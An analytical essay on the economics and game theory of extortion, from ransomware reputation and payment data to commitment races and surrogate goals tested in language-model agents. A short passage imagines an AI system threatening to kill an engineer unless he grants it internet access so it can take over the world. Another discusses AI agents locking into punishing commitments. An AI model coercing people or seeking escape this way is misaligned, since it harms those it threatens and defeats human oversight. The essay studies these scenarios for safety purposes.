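*Ransomware and Reputation* (Cartwright and Cartwright, 2019) models a criminal who attacks a new victim in each period. The victim decides whether to pay, and the criminal then decides whether to restore her files, which takes him some work because victims need help with decryption. She expects to lose the files if she doesn't pay, so p is 1. She pays if the ransom is below the value of her files times the probability, in her estimate, of getting them back. That probability is 1 − q, so her rule is the same as the Countess's.

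What the criminal should do depends on how victims form their beliefs. If they can't tell one kind of ransomware from another, his conduct hardly affects what they expect, and he does best never to restore anything. If one betrayal would end all trust in him, he should restore files even if he cares very little about the future. In one example, files are worth between 0 and 1 to different victims and restoring them costs him 0.01. A discount factor of about 0.04 is then enough. (Cartwright and Cartwright give 0.02, but their figure leaves out the chance that the next victim won't pay.)

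In another version of the model, victims look at what share of the last n people who paid got their files back. One betrayal lowers that share by 1/n until n more people have paid. If n is 1, a single betrayal ruins the criminal. But suppose n is 100, restoring files costs 0.1, and his discount factor is 0.9. A betrayal then saves him 0.1 and costs him at most about 0.05 in lower ransoms. In simulations with 1,000 victims, a patient criminal with low costs earned most by restoring the files of everyone who paid. An impatient one with higher costs usually earned more by restoring none, since he could collect a good deal before victims caught on.

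If we ignore the cost of restoring files, the model implies that a criminal whom everyone trusts should demand 0.5, which half of the victims will pay. If victims see only a 60% chance of getting their files back, he should cut the demand to 0.3, and half will still pay. If he keeps asking for 0.5, only the 17% of victims whose files are worth more than about 0.83 will pay. A reputation for breaking his word can therefore lead to smaller ransoms or fewer payers, depending on whether he lowers his demand.

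So far, the promise has been one that victims can check. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) points out that a victim who buys a key can test it immediately, while one who pays for deletion may get only a message saying the data were deleted. Until the data appear somewhere, a criminal who secretly keeps them has the same record as one who deletes them. He has a reason not to publish them openly, but his reputation gives him no reason to delete them. *Game Theory of Data-selling Ransomware*, which models criminals who can also sell what they steal, similarly finds that reputation is critical in the older kinds of ransomware but not in the newer kind.

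### What happened after victims paid

LockBit supplied ransomware to independent hackers, known as affiliates, who carried out the attacks. In February 2024, police from several countries took over its servers and found data from victims who had paid, according to the British National Crime Agency's *International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group*. The agency later added, in *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, that LockBit did not routinely delete stolen data after payment and that many of the decryption programs it sold had not worked. After an attack on a children's hospital in 2022, LockBit apologized and claimed to have expelled the affiliate responsible, but he stayed and built 127 more attacks.

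Many lawyers and security specialists had advised victims to pay LockBit, according to *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) by Coveware, a Veeam-owned company that helps victims respond to extortion. Their reasons were that LockBit seemed to have a strong financial incentive to keep its promises and that data rarely appeared soon after a payment. The usual argument that future income keeps a threatener honest failed here because nobody outside could see whether LockBit had deleted anything. According to the headline of *Did LockBit really delete your data if you paid them* (2024), even the affiliates didn't know that LockBit hadn't deleted the data, so some of those who promised deletion may have been sincere.

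Keeping the data broke the promise, but a victim who had paid was harmed only if somebody later used the data. The seizure therefore shows that q was higher than advisers had thought, but not that it was close to 1.

A ransomware group's broken promise to one of its own partners exposed Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of the American health system, to a second ransom demand. Hackers using the ransomware of a group called ALPHV, or BlackCat, attacked the company in February 2024, and its parent, UnitedHealth, paid about $22 million. An affiliate then complained on a criminal forum that ALPHV had kept the whole sum, and said that he still had the data. In April another group, RansomHub, demanded a second payment and published samples. ALPHV's cheating gave the affiliate, who had the data but no share of the ransom, a reason to extort the company again, although cheating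 a partner would normally be weak evidence about how a group treats its victims.

In December 2024, a hacker stole data on more than 60 million students and 9 million teachers from PowerSchool, an American school software company. The company paid, and The Record reports that the hacker sent a video that appeared to show the data being deleted. In May 2025, PowerSchool (2025) told its customers that someone was using the same data to extort school districts. Education Week (2025) notes that this person or group may or may not have been the one PowerSchool paid. Who it was made little difference to the districts, since q has to include harm from anyone who got the data through the criminal.

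A victim who pays a criminal to delete stolen data may still be exposed to others, including people who rob that criminal. In June 2026 a new group, Icarus, stole customer records from the software company Klue, which reportedly paid for their deletion. Coveware says a separate criminal group then turned out to have the victims' names and samples of the data. In the same month MIP Holdings, a South African company, paid a group called The Gentlemen to delete stolen data. The group later began listing MIP's clients on its website to extort them too, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026). A Coveware specialist interviewed in ASCII.jp's *「身代金を払えば復元できる」は過去の幻想* (2026) mentions a victim who had to pay eight times.

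Payment can also fail to keep the attack itself secret. In *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), Coveware reports that one group's leaked chat logs contained the names of several victims who had paid to keep their cases out of the news.

These cases don't show how large q is. They became known because something went wrong, and companies seldom announce that they paid and nothing further happened.

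### How many victims still pay

Coveware publishes the share of its own clients who pay ransoms. According to Veeam, the share was 28% in the first quarter of 2024, rose to 36% in the second, and had fallen to 19% by the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record. Coveware reports a slight rise in the third quarter of 2026, well within the usual variation.

Other sources give quite different figures. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimates that 28% of victims paid in 2025, down from 62.8% in 2024 and 78.9% in 2022 (reported in TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge*). It also says that attacks rose by 50% in 2025 while the number of payments stayed about the same. Those changes alone would have reduced the rate only to about 42%, so Chainalysis may have counted victims differently in the two years. In a survey by the security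 company Sophos, *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 48% of victims with encrypted data had paid, close to the four-year average of about 50%.

The table separates payments by what the criminals were offering. The Coveware figures for the third quarter of 2025 come from Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows*.

| Victims | Period | Share who paid |
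|---|---|---|
| Files encrypted (Sophos) | 2026 survey | 48% |
| All cases (Chainalysis) | 2025 | 28% |
| All cases (Coveware) | July–September 2025 | 23% |
| Data stolen, nothing encrypted (Coveware) | July–September 2025 | 19% |
| All cases (Coveware) | April–June 2026 | 19% |
| Data stolen, nothing encrypted (Coveware) | April–June 2026 | 15% |

Victims seem less willing to pay for deletion than for a key, as one would expect if they put q higher for deletion. But the gap is modest among Coveware's clients. If half of its cases in the spring of 2026 involved theft alone, about 23% of the other victims paid, compared with 15% of the theft-only victims. The gap between Coveware's and Sophos's figures is larger, and probably has more to do with which victims each one covers. Coveware warns that its cases are not a representative sample.

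The timing also makes it hard to attribute the decline to broken promises. Coveware's payment rate rose in the quarter after the police exposed LockBit. Between the two periods in the table, the rate for theft alone and the overall rate both fell by four percentage points. If the main cause were victims' distrust of promises to delete stolen data, the rate for theft alone should have fallen faster.

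Doubt about p is not a promising explanation either. In 2026 the train manufacturer Stadler Rail and the state government of Berlin each publicly refused to pay, and the criminals published the stolen data both times.

A better explanation is that victims now have less to lose by refusing. Help Net Security's *Enterprise ransom demands nearly double with median hitting $2 million* (2026) reports that in Sophos's survey of large companies, about two-thirds of those with encrypted data used backups to restore it, though just over half still paid and recovered data. Many companies also have to report a theft to regulators and customers whether or not they pay, so the harm from disclosing it gives them no reason to pay. Chainalysis also credits police action and mistakes by the criminals, such as ransomware that victims could decrypt for free.

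Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) compares several mass data thefts by the group CL0P. About a quarter of victims paid in its 2021 campaign, and Coveware recorded no payments in a 2024 campaign. In a campaign between these two, many victims could work out for themselves what CL0P had taken. The data stolen in the 2024 campaign were not very sensitive. Coveware says no single factor explains the decline.

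Payments also have not shrunk steadily as trust declined. Chainalysis reports that the median payment rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025. Coveware's average payment reached $1.88 million in the second quarter of 2026 before falling to $1.03 million in the third, while its median rose from $150,000 to $400,000. One possible explanation is that criminals didn't lower their demands as q rose, so only victims with the most to lose still paid. Law firms, for example, paid large sums in 2026 to stop criminals from publishing their clients' secrets. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports another explanation, that some victims pay more hoping to persuade the criminals to delete the data.

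Coveware expects some criminals to go back to encrypting files, which would let them sell something victims can check. But stealing data is quicker and easier, so criminals may prefer a weaker threat they can make against more victims.

### A new name

A threatener can escape a bad record by changing his name. With a uniform prior, the Countess puts q, the chance that he betrays her after she pays, at 0.5 for a stranger. A Baron who has betrayed 6 people in 8 therefore gains by changing his name, while one who has betrayed 3 in 8 should keep it. But the Countess can anticipate this. Suppose 60% of new names belong to renamed men who betray 80% of payers, and the rest to real newcomers who betray half. The average betrayal rate is then 68%, so nobody with a new name can demand more than 32, and real newcomers have to accept smaller payments because of other people's betrayals.

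The names of active ransomware groups change quickly. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) reports that 117 groups claimed victims in the third quarter of 2026, and that 42 of them had not been seen doing so before. Some of these may be old groups under new names. Veeam notes that advisers have much less history by which to judge one-person and small operations, which made up 17% of its cases in the second quarter.

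A threatener that takes a new name also loses any record of carrying out threats. LockBit kept its name after the police seizure and tried to look active by listing old victims and claiming other groups' attacks. It then listed fewer victims in each successive quarter of 2026. Its loss of credibility may have contributed to the decline, but so may sanctions, arrests and affiliates leaving for rival groups.

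### Staged exchange and guarantors

A threatener whom nobody trusts with a large payment can ask for several small ones. Suppose the Countess thinks there is a 40% chance that the Baron is a cheat who will take her money and expose her anyway, and a 60% chance that he is honest. She won't pay 80 for all her letters, because she would lose 0.4 × 180 + 0.6 × 80 = 120 on average by paying and only 100 by refusing.

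He could instead divide the letters into ten equally damaging bundles and sell them for 8 each. If he takes her first payment and keeps the bundle, she stops paying, having lost only 8 in addition to her reputation. Her average loss is now 0.4 × 108 + 0.6 × 80 = 91.2, so she should start paying. A more cunning cheat might return nine bundles and keep the last, but he could then do only a tenth of the damage.

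This works for original letters that the Baron hasn't copied. A ransomware group could similarly unlock one server at a time. It doesn't work for stolen data, because a criminal who deletes a tenth of the files for a tenth of the ransom may have another copy of everything.

The Baron could also leave a deposit with a banker, who would pay it to the Countess if the letters ever appeared. If he could sell the letters for 30, the deposit would have to be more than 30. It would also have to be less than 100, or she would gain by publishing them herself. She would have to trust the banker instead of the Baron, and the banker would have to hold the deposit for as long as the letters could do harm. If someone stole the letters from the Baron, as apparently happened to Icarus, the Baron would lose his deposit without having betrayed anyone, so he might be unwilling to leave one.

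Alternatively, the banker could hold the Countess's payment in escrow until the Baron delivers. This suits the sale of a decryption key, which the buyer can test before the banker releases the money. It does not suit a promise to delete data, because the buyer can never know that the data has been deleted.

Criminals use third parties to settle disputes among themselves. The founder of the ransomware group The Gentlemen apparently once led a team of affiliates for another group, Qilin. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026), he took a complaint about an unpaid share to an underground forum, lost, and started his own group. He attracted former colleagues by offering them 90% of each ransom instead of the usual 70% to 80%. Such forums can also ban people, and Trend Micro reports that a ban made it harder for LockBit's administrator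 to reassure affiliates after the police seizure. Victims have no comparable place to complain, and a banker who guaranteed a blackmailer's promises would probably be committing a crime.

### Code from a known promise-breaker

Suppose the Baron who betrayed three people in eight now shows the Countess a machine programmed to burn her letters if she pays and send them to a newspaper if she refuses. If she understands the program completely, and is certain that the machine holds the only copies and that nobody can replace or bypass the program, she should expect the machine to do what it is programmed to do, whatever the Baron's record.

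She will rarely be certain, so let e be the probability that the Baron will regain control of the letters after she pays. Then q is e times the probability that he would betray her if he could. If e is 0.1 and she estimates from his record that the probability of betrayal is 0.4, then q is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, and she should pay anything up to 96. Without the machine, he would have to keep his next 90 promises to bring her estimate of q down to 0.04. Even if she were sure that he would betray her given the chance, q would be only 0.1.

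His record also bears on e. The three betrayals suggest that he may look for a way around the program, but they don't show that he can find one. A history of replacing programs he had called final would be worse. If he has replaced two out of six, the uniform-prior formula gives an e of 3/8, or 0.375. If he would betray her whenever he could, q is also 0.375, and she should pay at most 62.5.

The same history weakens the threat of a Baron who wants to avoid a scandal. He would replace the program after a refusal, so p would be 0.625 and q would be 0, which again gives a force of 62.5. In either case, she should ask how he replaced the earlier programs. If he could replace them only because he kept a password, and this machine has none, the two earlier replacements are much weaker evidence of what he can do now.

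Readable code is least helpful when the promise is to destroy something that is easy to copy. PowerSchool could have inspected the program that deleted its stolen data and confirmed that it worked, without learning whether the criminals had another copy. A group's record is better evidence of whether it kept one, especially if police have found data on its servers that it had promised to delete.

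## When the target can commit too

So far, the Countess has judged the Baron's threats and promises and then chosen her best reply. But she could also commit to a reply in advance. Suppose she submits the program AlwaysRefuse, which never pays, and the Baron can read it before he decides whether to threaten her. He would then have nothing to gain from a threat.

### A visible policy of refusal

The argument for such a policy has five steps:

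1. The Baron threatens the Countess only if he expects to do better than by leaving her alone, which gives him 0.
2. A threat makes him better off only if she pays. If she refuses, he gets −100 if he has bound himself and 0 if he was bluffing.
3. He can find out whether she would pay before he binds himself.
4. She has bound herself to refuse, and nothing he does can change that.
5. He therefore leaves her alone. She gets 0, while a Countess who would have paid gets −10.

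Parfit's threat-ignorers rely on the same reasoning, and an updateless agent would follow it without having to bind itself first. Most of the risk is in the third step. If the Baron can't read her policy, or doesn't bother to, he may threaten her anyway. Refusing is therefore the better policy only if the chance of such a threat is below the demand divided by the harm (10% here), as with other blackmailers who don't predict their victims.

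People and governments can commit to refusing a threatener's demands by making themselves worse off if they give in. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of a target who publicly announces that she will never pay, so that paying would damage her credibility. The paper also describes a case where such a policy failed. The major Western powers pledged through the G8 not to pay ransoms for hostages, but only the United States and Britain kept the pledge.

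*Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”*, a question posted online, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's defense of refusing to give in to threats. He argues that nobody gains by threatening a rock, and that behaving like one is easy. A rational agent should therefore do at least as well as a rock, unless it faces someone who will accept a loss to punish its particular way of making decisions.

His example adds a third option, Nuke, to the Prisoner's Dilemma. If either player chooses it, both get −100. The players can read each other's programs. One of them might submit a program that nukes unless the other cooperates, in which case it defects. With the payoffs used earlier for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply to each kind of target is as follows:

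| Target's program | Other player's best program | Result (other player, target) |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects, like a rock | Defect | (1, 1) |
| Cooperates when threatened | Threaten to nuke, then defect | (4, 0) |
| Cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it | Cooperate | (3, 3) |

A target who gives in to threats does worse than a rock, which can't respond to them. But a rock can't accept a good offer either, so it never gets the payoff of 3 from mutual cooperation. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent benefits from being able to respond to offers but not from being able to respond to threats.

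The person who posted the question replies that he would nuke rocks on purpose, to show his other victims that turning themselves into rocks won't protect them. Nuking a rock leaves him 101 worse off, because he gets −100 instead of 1. Each victim who surrenders brings him 3 more than mutual defection would, so nuking a rock is worthwhile only if it makes at least 34 others surrender.

This threatener fits Yudkowsky's exception but shows that it may be broad, since someone can have an ordinary financial reason to punish agents who refuse. That reason disappears if the other players can no longer change their programs, because they then couldn't learn from seeing others punished.

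A target can also commit to striking back. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice can press a button that destroys $10,000 of Bob's money and costs her $500. Suppose Bob has a button too, which destroys $2,000 of her money and $1,000 of his, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out her threat would now cost her $2,500. If she demands $1,000, the threat is worth making only if the chance that he complies is above 71%, compared with 33% before. But refusing would now cost Bob $11,000, so he has slightly more reason to pay. He also has to make his counterthreat credible, and Alice may take his preparations as a sign that he is about to threaten her.

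### Telling a threat from a hard bargain

To refuse threats and accept offers, the Countess has to tell them apart, and she can't do that from her payoffs alone. Suppose a doctor offers to sell her, for 10, a medicine that would prevent an illness as bad for her as the scandal. She loses 10 if she pays and 100 if she refuses, just as with the Baron. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over the gains from trade.

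The two cases differ in what would have happened if the other person had left her alone. She would have been safe without the Baron but ill without the doctor. But this default is often unclear. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests defining it as what each person would have done to maximize their own utility, and admits that the idea remains vague.

Suppose a man sees a child drowning and asks the parents for $1,000 to pull him out. This is a threat if he would otherwise have saved the child for nothing, and an offer of a service if he would otherwise have walked on. Parents who paid only for offers would therefore give people a reason to become callous, or to seem so. By this test, the Baron who would gain 5 from the scandal is also offering a service, because he would talk if the Countess could not pay him.

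The two sides in a dispute may also start from different defaults. When firefighters strike for higher pay, the city may accuse the union of endangering people, and the union may say the same of the city. A law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency is technically extortion if they would otherwise have done nothing. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that people accept such laws because the average person gains from them. Average gain may be a good way to judge a general practice, but it doesn't settle how the Countess's program should classify a particular demand.

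Hard bargaining is especially difficult to classify. Suppose two partners can earn 10 together and nothing apart, and one says he will walk away unless he gets 8. Walking away would leave him with nothing, so he needs a commitment to make the threat believable, as the Baron does. A partner who accepts any positive share invites such demands. Refusing anything below 5 discourages them, but it leaves both partners with nothing if the other is equally determined to get 6.

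### Which side treats the other as fixed

Armstrong argues that the Baron succeeds because he chooses "blackmail" by comparing how the Countess would reply to each of his four tactics, while she takes his choice as given and replies to it. Armstrong uses Yudkowsky's term for the Baron's position, a "superior epistemic vantage".

The Baron and the Countess can't both be right that the other treats their choice as fixed. The payoffs don't determine which of them is right, and Armstrong claims only that the Baron wins if he is. If the Countess is right instead, she considers how he would respond to each of her options. He would leave her alone if she were certain to refuse, so she refuses.

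| Who treats the other's choice as fixed | What happens | Result (Baron, Countess) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the Countess | He threatens and she pays | (10, −10) |
| Only the Baron | She refuses and he leaves her alone | (0, 0) |
| Neither | He threatens and she refuses | (−100, −100) |

Someone else can also hold this position on her behalf. Armstrong gives her a brother, the Archduke of Respectability, who threatens to shoot the Baron if he chooses "blackmail" or "blabbermouth". If the Baron treats this threat as fixed, he keeps quiet.

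The argument for refusal therefore assumes that the Baron will adapt to the Countess's policy. But he has the same reason to ignore her policy as she has to ignore his. She reasons that if she refuses whatever he does, a Baron who foresees this will leave her alone. He can reason that if he threatens her whatever her policy is, a Countess who foresees this will pay. The table shows what happens when each of them adapts or doesn't:

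| (Baron, Countess) | She pays if he has bound himself | She refuses whatever he does |
|---|---|---|
| He threatens only people who would pay | (10, −10) | (0, 0) |
| He threatens her whatever her policy is | (10, −10) | (−100, −100) |

Two of these combinations are equilibria. In one, she always refuses and he adapts by leaving her alone. In the other, he always threatens and she adapts by paying. It isn't an equilibrium for both to adapt, because she can gain 10 by switching to a fixed refusal. As in other program games, being able to read each other's code doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach. *Factors of extortion scenarios* likewise finds no obvious solution even for agents that can simulate each other perfectly.

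Like a follower of functional decision theory, the Countess could instead pay only people who would have threatened her whatever she did. But the Baron would then gain by becoming someone who threatens regardless. To prevent this, she could also refuse anyone who had made himself that way to get paid. Similarly, a driver might swerve for a boulder that fell by itself but not for one that somebody rolled into the road to make drivers swerve.

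To follow that policy, she needs to know why the Baron's program is the way it is, which its source code may not show. The Baron could also adopt the mirror image of her rule and punish anyone who became a refuser in order to avoid threats.

Other considerations might favor either targets or threateners. Extortion destroys value when it fails, so agents who don't know which role they will have are given a reason to support measures against it. Targets could agree to punish anyone who makes threats, but *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that each target would prefer to leave the effort to the others. A threatener can also look for the least prepared targets.

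### When both sides bind themselves

The worst result occurs if each side binds itself without knowing that the other has done so. The economist Vincent Crawford analyzed this problem in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982). In his model, each bargainer decides whether to try to commit to a demand, and learns only afterwards how much it would lose by backing down. If their demands are incompatible and both would lose too much by backing down, they reach an impasse, even though both may have acted rationally.

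In a simplified version, two partners split 10 equally unless at least one commits to demanding 8. Each can try to commit, and each attempt has a 50% chance of succeeding. If only one partner succeeds, that partner gets 8 and the other gets 2. If both succeed, both get nothing.

| A partner's average | The other doesn't try | The other tries |
|---|---|---|
| If he doesn't try | 5 | 3.5 |
| If he tries | 6.5 | 3.75 |

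Each side does better by trying to commit, whatever the other does. Both therefore try, reach an impasse a quarter of the time, and average 3.75 instead of 5. If attempts succeeded 80% of the time, trying would no longer be worthwhile against a side that was also trying. Each side would then want to be the only one to try, and would gain by showing the other that it had already committed.

When both agents can commit, they may race to do so first. Kokotajlo (2019) describes this race in *The "Commitment Races" problem* for agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone likely to give in, and will itself give in to any credible threat unless its reputation matters enough. Whichever agent commits first can therefore control what the other does, so each has a reason to commit as soon as possible, although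 both would benefit from learning more first.

An agent can commit "first" without being earlier in time, if it binds itself before learning what the other has committed to. An agent that thinks for longer may discover that another has already bound itself, and will then have to adapt. To avoid this, an agent may bind itself before it has worked out what a sensible commitment would be.

In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AI systems bind themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

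Suppose each side could gain at most 10, and the best available agreements lie on two line segments, one from (0, 10) to (8, 6) and the other from (8, 6) to (10, 0). The Nash solution is (8, 6), while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side about 6.67. If the first system insists on 8 and the second on 6.67, no agreement satisfies both, and they are committed to fighting over a fairly small difference.

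Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may make bad commitments, because the pressure to commit early may make them choose before they have thought through the consequences. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she could have made that threat binding.

Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that AI systems could commit themselves more easily, by changing their code, and that some might be harder to retaliate against. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem.

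*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent AI could escape a commitment race by not simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitment. An April 2025 update to the post reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument, but suggested that the method might still keep a small overlap between two demands from turning into a disaster.

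Another possible remedy is a waiting period, during which each side could see what the other had announced and withdraw its own commitment before it became binding. But both sides would have to accept the delay before either had bound itself, and they might then compete to be the last to withdraw.

### Whether it pays to commit first

In *Commitment and Extortion*, Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007) examine when it is better to commit earlier. They assume that commitments are absolutely binding and that players make them in a fixed order. A player who commits to a single action may lose by going first, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the other player then knows how to win.

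The result changes if players can make conditional commitments, which specify a response to each action by those who commit later. Harrenstein and colleagues prove that in games with two players, going first then never hurts. They give a procedure for finding the best commitment:

1. Find the outcome that is best for the player who commits first, and promise to do your part in it.
2. For every other action the opponent could take, threaten the response that would be worst for them.
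3. If none of the threatened outcomes is better for the opponent than the promised one, make this commitment.
4. Otherwise, try the first player's next-best outcome.

One of their examples has these payoffs:

| (Row, Column) | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Bottom | (1, 3) | (3, 1) |

Without commitments, Column plays Left, which is better for Column whatever Row does, and Row plays Top. Both get 2. If Column commits first, Column can promise to play Left if Row plays Bottom and threaten to play Right if Row plays Top. Row then gets 1 from Bottom and 0 from Top, so Row plays Bottom and Column gets 3.

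If Row commits first, Row would like the outcome to be Bottom and Right, which gives Row 3. But that outcome gives Column only 1, and Column can get at least 2 by playing Left, whatever Row threatens. Row therefore has to settle for 2, which is still better than the 1 Row gets by going second.

The general result holds because any outcome a player gets by going second must give the opponent at least as much as the opponent could secure against the player's harshest responses. A player who goes first can therefore promise the same outcome and threaten those responses if the opponent does anything else. Going first is worth 10 to both the Baron and the Countess, since she pays him 10 if he commits first and nothing if she does.

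With three players, committing first can hurt a player even if commitments are conditional. In one such game, two allies want an outcome that gives each of them 2 and the third player 1. The third player prefers an outcome that gives her 2 and each ally 1. If the ally whose threats are weak commits first, she gets the outcome she prefers. If his partner commits first and he commits last, the partner can threaten her effectively and both allies get 2.

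Harrenstein and colleagues don't examine what determines the order in which players commit. Their result for two-player games helps explain why the players might race to commit, since neither loses by committing first if the other will see the commitment and adapt.

If one agent predicts better than the other, that may determine the order of their commitments. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that the worse predictor may gain, because the better predictor can verify the other's commitments. The Baron gained from being readable for this reason, and the Countess can too. If he can read her perfectly but she can't read him, he will know that she has bound herself to refuse, while his own commitment won't raise p.

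The same analysis describes an AI system that demands an internet connection from an engineer called Bob, and threatens to kill him if it later takes over the world without his help. The system may be able to predict Bob, but it's unclear how it could convince him that it would bother to kill him once it had won. Bob can benefit from this weakness only if he can really commit to a policy and the system adapts to that commitment. Committing would not help him against a system that had already bound itself to ignore his policy.

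### Giving in some of the time

A fixed refusal is disastrous if the threat comes anyway. Yudkowsky has proposed a milder policy for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the sum is $10 and the responder considers $5 fair. She accepts an offer of $4 with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the proposer averages slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5 and would have done better to offer $5. An offer of $1 would leave him with $9, so she accepts it with a probability slightly below 5/9.

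The same method works against threats. Consider a game of Chicken in which a driver gets 5 by going straight while the other swerves, and the driver who swerves loses 1. A crash costs each of them 100. They could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each 2 on average. If one driver instead commits himself to going straight, the other can swerve with a probability of 97%. The committed driver then averages

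0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85,

which is less than the 2 he would have got from the coin toss. The other driver loses 3.97 on average, far less than the 100 she would lose by never swerving. But they still crash 3% of the time.

The Countess can use this policy if she regards 0 as the Baron's fair payoff. He gains from threatening her only if the chance that she pays is above 10/11, or about 91%, so she can pay slightly less often than that. The last column shows how likely an unprovoked threat can be before she would do better to pay every time:

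| How often she pays | Baron's average result from a threat | Her average loss if he threatens her | The policy beats always paying if the chance of a threat is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 10 | 10 | – |
| 90% | −1 | 19 | 53% |
| 80% | −12 | 28 | 36% |
| Never | −100 | 100 | 10% |

If some Barons can't read her source code or don't care what it says, paying 90% of the time is therefore much safer than never paying. But the right probability depends on the Baron's payoffs. If the scandal would cost him 50 instead of 100, he would make an average profit of 4 by threatening a Countess who pays 90% of the time. He therefore has a reason to exaggerate how much the scandal would cost him. If she knows nothing about his payoffs, she may have to refuse every time.

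The target has the same commitment problem as a Baron who threatens to draw lots. Once he has bound himself and threatened her, she loses 10 by paying and an average of 19 by drawing lots. She would rather pay, so her threat to draw works only if he believes she will do it.

A stubborn Baron can also overcome mild resistance with small losses. If he wants to teach future victims that he threatens people whatever their policy is, he loses only 1 per threat on average when she pays 90% of the time, compared with 100 if she never paid. The policy makes each threat slightly unprofitable on its own, but it doesn't resolve the symmetry objection.

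Repeated offers cause another problem in bargaining. Suppose the proposer first offers $1 out of $10 and then offers $5 if the responder refuses. If the responder applies her rule to each offer separately, the proposer averages about $7.20. She could refuse to consider a second offer, but then she would also lose deals when the other side had a good reason to improve its terms.

### Making failed threats less harmful

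The other remedy leaves the threat as likely to succeed but reduces the damage when the target refuses. A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and nobody worse off. In 2022 Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied "safe Pareto improvements". These are changes to the instructions people give their representatives that leave nobody worse off, regardless of how the representatives would otherwise have bargained.

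A surrogate goal, which Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017, is a special case. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, a businessman who lets an AI agent make decisions for him. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob instructs his agent to care just as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. She can now threaten to burn the money instead. Her chance of success and her costs are the same, but Bob loses nothing if she carries out the threat.

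Suppose the Countess similarly hires a lawyer to deal with the Baron, and the lawyer treats a threat by the Baron to burn 100 of his own wealth exactly like a threat to reveal the affair. If the lawyer refuses 5% of the time, the average results are:

| Baron's threat | Baron | Countess |
|---|---|---|
| To reveal the affair | 4.5 | −14.5 |
| To burn 100 of his own wealth | 4.5 | −9.5 |

The Baron loses nothing by this arrangement, so he has less reason to resist it than to resist a policy of refusal. The Countess also doesn't have to judge who would win a contest of commitments. But she still pays most of the time, and he is merely indifferent between the two threats. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. A threatener who doesn't know about the surrogate goal, or ignores it, may then meet more refusals and do more real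 harm.

The arrangement also has to be credible. When the Baron threatens to burn his money, the Countess would prefer to dismiss her lawyer and keep her 10, because she loses nothing if the Baron's money burns. If the Baron suspects she can do this, he will go back to threatening to reveal the affair. A surrogate goal might also attract threats from people who would otherwise make none. Someone who would never expose a friend's secret might feel free to threaten to burn his own money.

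Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether agents based on language models could treat ordinary and surrogate threats alike. They wrote 101 scenarios with help from GPT-4, then checked and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading rumors about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

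They compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained the model on example responses, so that it answered surrogate threats as it had answered ordinary ones.
- A three-step procedure used separate conversations. The model first decided whether a text contained a surrogate threat. If it did, the model rewrote it as the matching ordinary threat. A fresh conversation, with no mention of surrogate goals, then produced the response.
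- The fourth method used the same three steps, but with a model trained specially for the rewriting.

The separate conversations are meant to prevent the model from giving in less often because it knows that nobody will really be hurt.

The researchers sampled each model 20 times per scenario and compared how often it gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary threat. They also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn, for example in a bush fire, but nobody was making a threat, to check whether the model had begun to protect money from fire in general.

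| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Change in behavior when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, no step-by-step reasoning | Much worse than the others | More than 10% |
| Simple prompt, with step-by-step reasoning | Much worse than the others | A little over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

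Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure also had little or no effect on tests of general ability. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus much worse at some of these tests, apparently because the model refused to answer more often, but the prompt didn't have this effect on GPT-4. Oesterheld and colleagues favor the three-step procedure because it had the fewest side effects.

The models were fairly old by the time the paper appeared. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024. It refused so many rewriting requests in the three-step procedure that only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable results. The researchers also had to adjust the instructions for the original behavior. Some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the task trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones.

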